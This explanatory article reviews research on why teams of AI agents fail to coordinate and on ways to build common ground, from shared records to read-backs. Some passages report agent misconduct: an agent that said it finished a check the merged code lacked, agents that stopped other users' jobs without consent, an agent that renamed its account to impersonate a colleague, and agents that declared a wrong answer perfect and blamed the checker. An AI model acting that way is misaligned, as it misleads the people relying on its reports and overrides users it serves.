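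A review of 50 failures found three main kinds of problem. In 42% of the failures, the main problem was expectation. An agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as though that work would not exist. In one case, an agent planned to call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said exactly where the function would go, but the first agent ignored this. Broken commitments accounted for another 32%. One agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it finished, but the merged program didn't contain it. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as an agent asking which approach its partner preferred and getting no reply.

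On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable, since every agent has to succeed. If the agents succeeded independently, the two-agent rate would imply that each had an 83% chance of success, and the rate would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual decline was steeper, so the agents were probably interfering with each other.

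Newer models still have this problem. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared different arrangements of agents on 47 of these tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent solved 26, and two agents working as ordinary partners solved 13. Two agents working under shared rules that the software enforced solved 28, though the two-task difference from the single agent could easily be chance.

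### Large teams on shared software

In one of Anthropic's tests of much larger teams, 45 agents searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws, using a forum to share advice and check each other's findings. The team of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. But the team could search more widely, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computing. Only 12 flaws turned up with both methods, so it was worthwhile to use both.

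Agents writing one program depend on each other much more than agents searching for flaws, which lose little when another agent misses one. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game for 12 hours. All the agents in a team ran the same model. To change the shared program, an agent submitted a *pull request*, a proposed change that the team could accept and merge. Anthropic measured what fraction of pull requests the team merged, and how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

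Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, often abandoning those that conflicted. In teams of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed only a few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did considerable work on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

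Keeping to separate files is not necessarily a failure. Many human teams divide their work this way, and some of the successful pairs in Khatua and colleagues' experiment divided the lines of code in advance. It becomes a problem when a job can't be divided cleanly, such as when two features require changes to the same function. We also can't tell from Anthropic's measures which team made the best game. All the games were bad, and giving agents specific roles or putting one in charge as chief executive made little difference.

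### Weak ability or a badly designed test

A simple explanation for these results is that the models were not good enough. The tax falls as models get stronger, and Mythos 5 did far better than its predecessors on hidden profiles. *CoCoBench* (2026) tested teams that plan physical tasks. The average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady. Chirra and colleagues also found that only the most capable models wrote programs that coordinated so well with strangers in the Hanabi and cooking games.

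But the agents could often do the task alone. A single agent could combine both views of Sun and colleagues' puzzles, and in many of the failed programming pairs, each agent could write its own feature. Some models are also much worse at cooperating than their solo work would suggest. *MECoBench* (2026) found this for InternVL3.5, although most of the models it tested did better with a second agent. Doing a task and sharing it with another agent seem to be different skills that usually improve together.

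Researchers can also create the difficulty by how they divide a task. One agent could have held all the information in these puzzles and programming tasks, so there was no good reason to use two. *TeamBench* (2026) gave agents separate roles and found large gains for some models that did badly alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 percentage points higher with a team. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, rose only from 35.6% to 37.8%, and a few models did worse. Some of this pattern may be chance, because a model that does badly in the solo test through bad luck will tend to score higher in the next one. Still, teams seem most likely to help when one agent can't manage the task.

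Some of the programming tasks were also faulty, according to Du and colleagues, who excluded 183 of the 652 as broken. Faulty tasks would lower all the scores but wouldn't explain the gap between working alone and working in pairs. If GPT-5 failed every broken task in both conditions, removing them would raise its success rate to 67% alone and 39% in pairs, leaving the pairs proportionally just as far behind. The faulty tasks do complicate the comparison with people. Human pairs could hardly have solved nine tasks in ten if more than a quarter of their tasks were broken, so they probably worked on a better selection. Even so, their success is strong evidence that two programmers can manage such work without seeing each other's changes.

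### Missing common ground or missing practice

The swapped coordinates and the disputed default setting are clear examples of agents relying on different assumptions without noticing. It is harder to say how common such cases are. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of earlier multi-agent systems into 14 types. One group, "inter-agent misalignment", covers failures in which agents don't correctly track each other's roles, knowledge or intentions. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often current agents fail in these ways.

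The label also covers many problems other than missing common ground. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 242 records with that label and found 39 in which one agent had clearly failed to take account of what another knew, believed or intended. In one, an agent kept asking for a password when it needed an access token, and the agent that was supposed to supply its credentials never pointed this out. Many of the other records lacked enough evidence to identify a better action, so 39 is a minimum.

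Common ground is also difficult to measure directly. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that a model may repeat its partner's words without sharing the partner's plan or goal, as some of the tangram results suggested. They therefore had people and GPT-4.1 solve a puzzle that required both partners to act, coordinate and correct mistakes. The results reproduced established findings about pairs of people but also clearly differed from them. People may also contribute to the difficulty. The paper cites a 2016 study in which people made less effort to clear up misunderstandings when they believed they were dealing with a machine.

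Agents may fail to establish common ground because they have had little practice with partners. Hao Zhu, one of the researchers behind the programming tests, told Stanford HAI in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that training teaches models not to use language socially. Khatua and colleagues suggest a more specific cause, which is that developers train models to check what users tell them. Such checking is sensible, but an agent that can't see its partner's code has to take some of the partner's reports on trust. This might explain why agents often ignored plans their partners had stated clearly, but not why one agent accepted a list of walls it had no way to check.

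Sun and colleagues' instructions worked, which fits the idea that agents already have many of the necessary skills but don't use them unprompted. Khatua and colleagues repeatedly revised their prompts to prevent particular failures, but this brought only small improvements. Neither result settles what training would do. Ishfaq and Melo trained a small model on their 39 cases to find out, but their settings changed the model so little that it gave the same answers as before.

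## Ways to build common ground between AI agents

The agents in most of those tests shared a goal. Agents that act for different people often don't, yet they may have to share a calendar or a budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator agent that received everyone's requests with a setup in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

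The 77 scenarios take place in four environments. Researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models, programmers competed to get fixes merged before a release, patients called a fully booked clinic with urgent problems, and groups ordered food or booked trips together. Current models could easily handle any one of the requests on its own. The table lists results for Claude Opus 5 first, then Claude Sonnet 5.

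| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Release deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing three of the environments, with 74 of the scenarios, as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

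One agent should probably serve everybody where it can. But people who already have their own assistants may not be willing to hand everything to a shared one, and agents from different companies will interact without anyone having planned it. Those agents need other ways to reach a shared understanding.

### Message formats and vocabularies

Designers first tried to build common ground into the messages. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US defence research project that began in the late 1980s. Each message has a sender, a receiver, some content and a label for the kind of act, such as telling or asking. The receiver can then at least tell whether content such as "raining" is a fact or a question.

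In the 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) drafted a standard based on Arcol, a language from France Télécom. Arcol defined messages by what the sender believed and intended. An agent could inform another of a fact only if it believed the fact, believed that the other agent did not, and intended the other agent to believe it. FIPA softened some of these conditions but kept the approach.

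The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody could check whether an agent obeyed such rules. Programs store information in many different ways, and an outsider can't tell from the code what a program believes. If two companies' agents had a dispute, nobody could show which one had broken the standard. The rules also forbade some useful messages. At the end of a negotiation, an agent could not repeat the agreed price to the other side, because it believed the other side already knew the price. People often repeat such details to make sure they have understood each other.

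Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. An agent that offers to deliver flour on payment of $900 has to deliver once the buyer pays, whether or not it intended to. The court in Embry's case similarly ignored what McKittrick had privately intended. A commitment specifies who owes what to whom, and on what condition, so anyone who can see the messages and the deliveries can work out who is in default. *Communication languages for multiagent systems* later applied Singh's approach to an existing library of message types.

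Public commitments make it easier to tell whether a promise exists, but the meaning of messages can still be unclear. In the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) writes that developers add to this problem because standard meanings rarely suit a particular application, so they add their own and don't document them. These undocumented meanings are background assumptions in software. Singh proposes that each application define its own message types, but this requires people to agree on a vocabulary for every trade and keep it up to date.

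The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in 2025 and then gave to the Linux Foundation, leaves most of the work of building common ground to its users. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, how to reach it and how to log in. One agent can send another a task, and the protocol defines the states the task can be in, such as working, waiting for more input, completed or failed. The "waiting for more input" state gives an agent a standard way to ask a question before it goes on. Neither agent has to reveal its memory or its tools.

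But the card describes the skills in ordinary language, and the request is often written that way too. An agent reports a task as completed when it has done what it took the request to mean. Companies can add extensions that define more, if both sides support them. Without such extensions, two agents can follow the protocol and still disagree about whether flour that reached a locked storeroom on Friday evening arrived "by Friday".

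Language models also make fixed formats less dependable. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a model's messages fit an expected format only approximately, and that their meaning can drift over several rounds without an obvious mistake in any one message. A format check can reject a message for lacking a date, but it can't detect that a date is wrong. Formats still help prevent errors like the one that misplaced the walls in Sun and colleagues' maze. If each message had labelled its two numbers "row" and "column", the agents could hardly have disagreed about which came first.

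### Records that every agent reads

A public record can give many agents the same information at once. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Erik Jones (2026) found that one can also restore good behaviour that agents lose in teams. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as somebody else's responsibility. It reliably helped to have a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements, or to put one agent in charge of safety. Letting agents criticise each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. A chat may work less well because each agent has to decide for itself which messages have settled something, though Jones's findings don't establish the reason.

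A good shared record can evidently replace a lot of conversation between agents. The clinic in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment had shared patient notes and a shared calendar. Agents running Opus 5 succeeded in 81.0% of cases there without messages, but only 69.5% when they could also message each other. Messages made little difference for most of the other models. In the budget environment, which had no such notes, agents that could not send messages achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

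Sharing information doesn't ensure that agents act on it. In some scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over several calls, some from relatives. In 80% of the cases where a team of Opus 5 agents failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to act on information from other callers, to book before ending the call, and not to offer urgent patients alternatives such as a waiting list in place of a booking. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. This was higher than the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator had not received these instructions and might have improved too.

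Without a shared record, agents may also repeat each other's work. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a programmer's account on Martin Fowler's website, describes two agents with different tasks in the same part of a program that each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before starting. A written summary might have spared one of them the effort if someone had kept it accurate.

### Acknowledgements and read-backs

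An agent that posts or sends a message doesn't yet know whether anyone has taken it in. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) draws on Clark's work to describe four steps. The recipient has to notice the message, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. Evidence of a later step is also evidence of the earlier ones, so "I'll book the two o'clock slot" is a better reply than "Received".

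Many of the group orders went wrong before the second step. In 94% to 99% of episodes, the special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's *context*, the text the model can draw on, in only 47% to 67% of episodes when it placed the order, because the agent often ordered before reading the message.

Paliskara and colleagues changed the software so that an agent could not place an order while it had unread messages. They tested this on episodes that had failed before, and also reran those episodes without the change because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck.

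| Change in the second attempt | Request honoured, Opus 5 | Request honoured, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No ordering with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Choosing a lead had no effect here, presumably because a lead can order too early as easily as anyone else. Reading the request did not fully solve the problem either, since agents honoured it only 56% to 68% of the time even when it was in their context.

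Klein and colleagues use the term *Basic Compact* for the usual, mostly unspoken agreement about what partners in joint work owe each other. Partners agree to acknowledge signals, convey how they understood them, and indicate what they are about to do. They also agree to act predictably, give up some short-term goals for the sake of the joint work, repair misunderstandings they notice, and say so if they intend to drop out.

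In one published example, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. If they haven't agreed to this directly, things can easily go wrong. Alice might take some side streets, and Bob might conclude that she is lost and give up. Or Bob might make a wrong turn, and Alice might conclude that he now knows the way and drive off. If they had agreed to travel together, each would owe the other a signal before leaving. An arrangement through a third person is weaker because Bob can't be sure what Alice has agreed to. AI agents have the same problem when their users have arranged for them to work together. The duty to signal before leaving would also apply to an agent that is about to lose its memory.

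An agent that gets no acknowledgement should find out why. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

A *read-back* covers most of these duties in one message. The receiver repeats an instruction as it understood it, as pilots do with air traffic control, and the sender corrects any mistake. Ben gave a read-back when he said "I'll fetch it on the 9th", but not when he said "will do". One read-back is usually enough, and no number of further confirmations would produce common knowledge, as the two generals problem shows.

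Some of the best human evidence comes from hospital shift changes. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues published a study of I-PASS, a handover method named for its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the arriving doctor restates the main points and asks questions. The researchers compared 10,740 admissions to nine children's units before and after staff learned the method.

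Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Cases of preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient, though training the staff took some extra time.

The study had no control group, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed. But the rate of unpreventable harm did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. The hospitals also introduced the whole package at once, including training and a written form, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the read-back.

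### Testing a term before committing

A read-back can miss a misunderstanding if the receiver repeats the sender's ambiguous words. Asking a question that separates the possible meanings works better, but models often need prompting to ask one. In *PARLEY* (2026), Hernandez and Wilson gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four kinds of puzzle in which the partners saw different things or could take different actions. In one kind, both agents saw the same grid, but one could place only crosses and the other only circles. The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles.

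The clearest sign of failure was ignoring feedback, which agents did in 78.5% of failed conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. One pair learned from a checking tool that their grid still had a mistake, but both agents declared the grid perfect and blamed the tool.

Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions to both agents' prompts, telling them to treat their first interpretation as a guess, never resubmit a rejected answer, change strategy after two failures, ask a specific question when something was unclear, and confirm that they understood each other before going on. The success rate rose to 70.5% over 200 new puzzles. It rose for all four kinds of puzzle, by 7 to 13 percentage points, though the gain on any single kind could have been due to chance.

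The gain resembles the one from Sun and colleagues' four instructions, but it is less informative about grounding because several of Hernandez and Wilson's instructions are just good advice for solving puzzles. They also did not test a prompt of the same length with different advice. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may benefit less.

Agents can also check whether they understand a term the same way by applying it to concrete cases. Suppose two cafés, each with a purchasing agent, order flour together for a shared storeroom. The agents agree to refuse the flour and buy elsewhere if it does not meet the term "delivery by Friday". If one accepts a delivery that the other refuses, the cafés will lose $500. Before committing, each agent writes down how it would judge three cases, and only then sees the other's answers.

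| Case | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| The lorry comes at 6 p.m. on Friday, after the storeroom has closed | On time | Late |
| The mill hands the flour to a carrier on Friday, and it arrives on Monday | Late | Late |
| Nine sacks arrive on Friday morning and the tenth on Saturday | Late | On time |

The agents have used the same three words for two different rules. They replace the words with "all ten sacks inside the storeroom by 4 p.m. on Friday" and try the cases again. They write their answers separately because an agent that sees its partner's answer first may just agree with it.

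The number of cases worth testing depends on how much a misunderstanding would cost. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the agents understand a new term differently, an undetected difference would cost $500, and each well-chosen case would reveal a difference half the time. The first case has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of revealing a difference, so it saves 0.1 × $500 = $50 on average. The second saves $25, the third $12.50 and the fourth $6.25. If each case costs $10 in computing and staff time, the agents should stop after three. If their answers match on all three, the chance of a hidden difference falls from 0.2 to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.8), or about 0.03.

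The agents would learn nothing from cases that every rule decides the same way, such as flour that arrives on Wednesday, which is on time under any of them. Similarly, the baker and the café's owner learned nothing about their contract from eight months of steady flour prices. Two copies of one model may also give matching answers that neither café's owner would accept, so the agents need to ask the owners about at least the doubtful cases, along with the mill, which has to deliver the flour.

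### Someone to decide

Agents that understand each other perfectly may still want different things done. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when each treats the other as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they are peers with no clear hierarchy. Its Claude Code documentation describes teams in which one agent leads and assigns tasks, though the others can also message each other directly.

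Leadership mattered most in the budget environment. As groups grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own, which improved results at every group size. When they also told the lead to rank the jobs by value, groups of four and eight users did better than they had with a single coordinator, but the largest groups did not.

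A leader supplies a public ranking, among other things, and agents may be able to use that ranking without the leader. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the release environment the release manager's order of priority and had a lead drop the least important fix, the teams reached 97% of the best achievable value. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well with no lead, and so did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last fix. These figures come from only five attempts at each of three scenarios.

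An agent can also take authority that nobody gave it. In the budget environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually scored higher in episodes with such interference, so a designer who looked only at the total score would reward agents for overruling other users. It is safer for the users, or someone they accept, to set the order of priority and name who settles disputes before the agents start.

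### Shared errors, delays and secrets

A shared record can spread a mistake as easily as a fact. Suppose ten agents need a delivery date, and each has a 2% chance of misreading it. If each looks it up separately, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets it wrong, but the others can notice the disagreement. If one agent looks it up and posts it for everyone, there is a 2% chance that all ten are wrong, and nothing in the record will look odd. The average number of mistaken agents is the same either way.

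Agents also tend to overlook signs of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. They think most could have been caught by independent checkers, a fixed statement of the task, or agents rechecking their beliefs against the world. They did not test these remedies, and a Claude model classified the runs. Still, it seems sensible for every entry in a shared record to name its source, so that an agent with doubts knows where to check.

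Checking and talking take time. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams wrote better programs than single agents, but one kind of team took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long. A team of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, to run the 74 MAMUBench scenarios once. Klein and colleagues note that people accept a nod in casual talk but test each other's understanding much more thoroughly when they draw up a contract. Agents could likewise save read-backs and test cases for steps that are expensive or hard to undo.

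Some of the context that would help is confidential. A coordinator does well because it sees every user's request, but some users won't want that. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* describes how hard it is for an agent serving several people to handle private information and conflicting aims at once. An assistant can often share a constraint without giving the reason. It might tell the others that its user has to eat by six, without mentioning the medicine she takes with food. But then the others can't tell a medical need from a preference, and if they always accommodate a firm deadline, every assistant has a reason to claim one.
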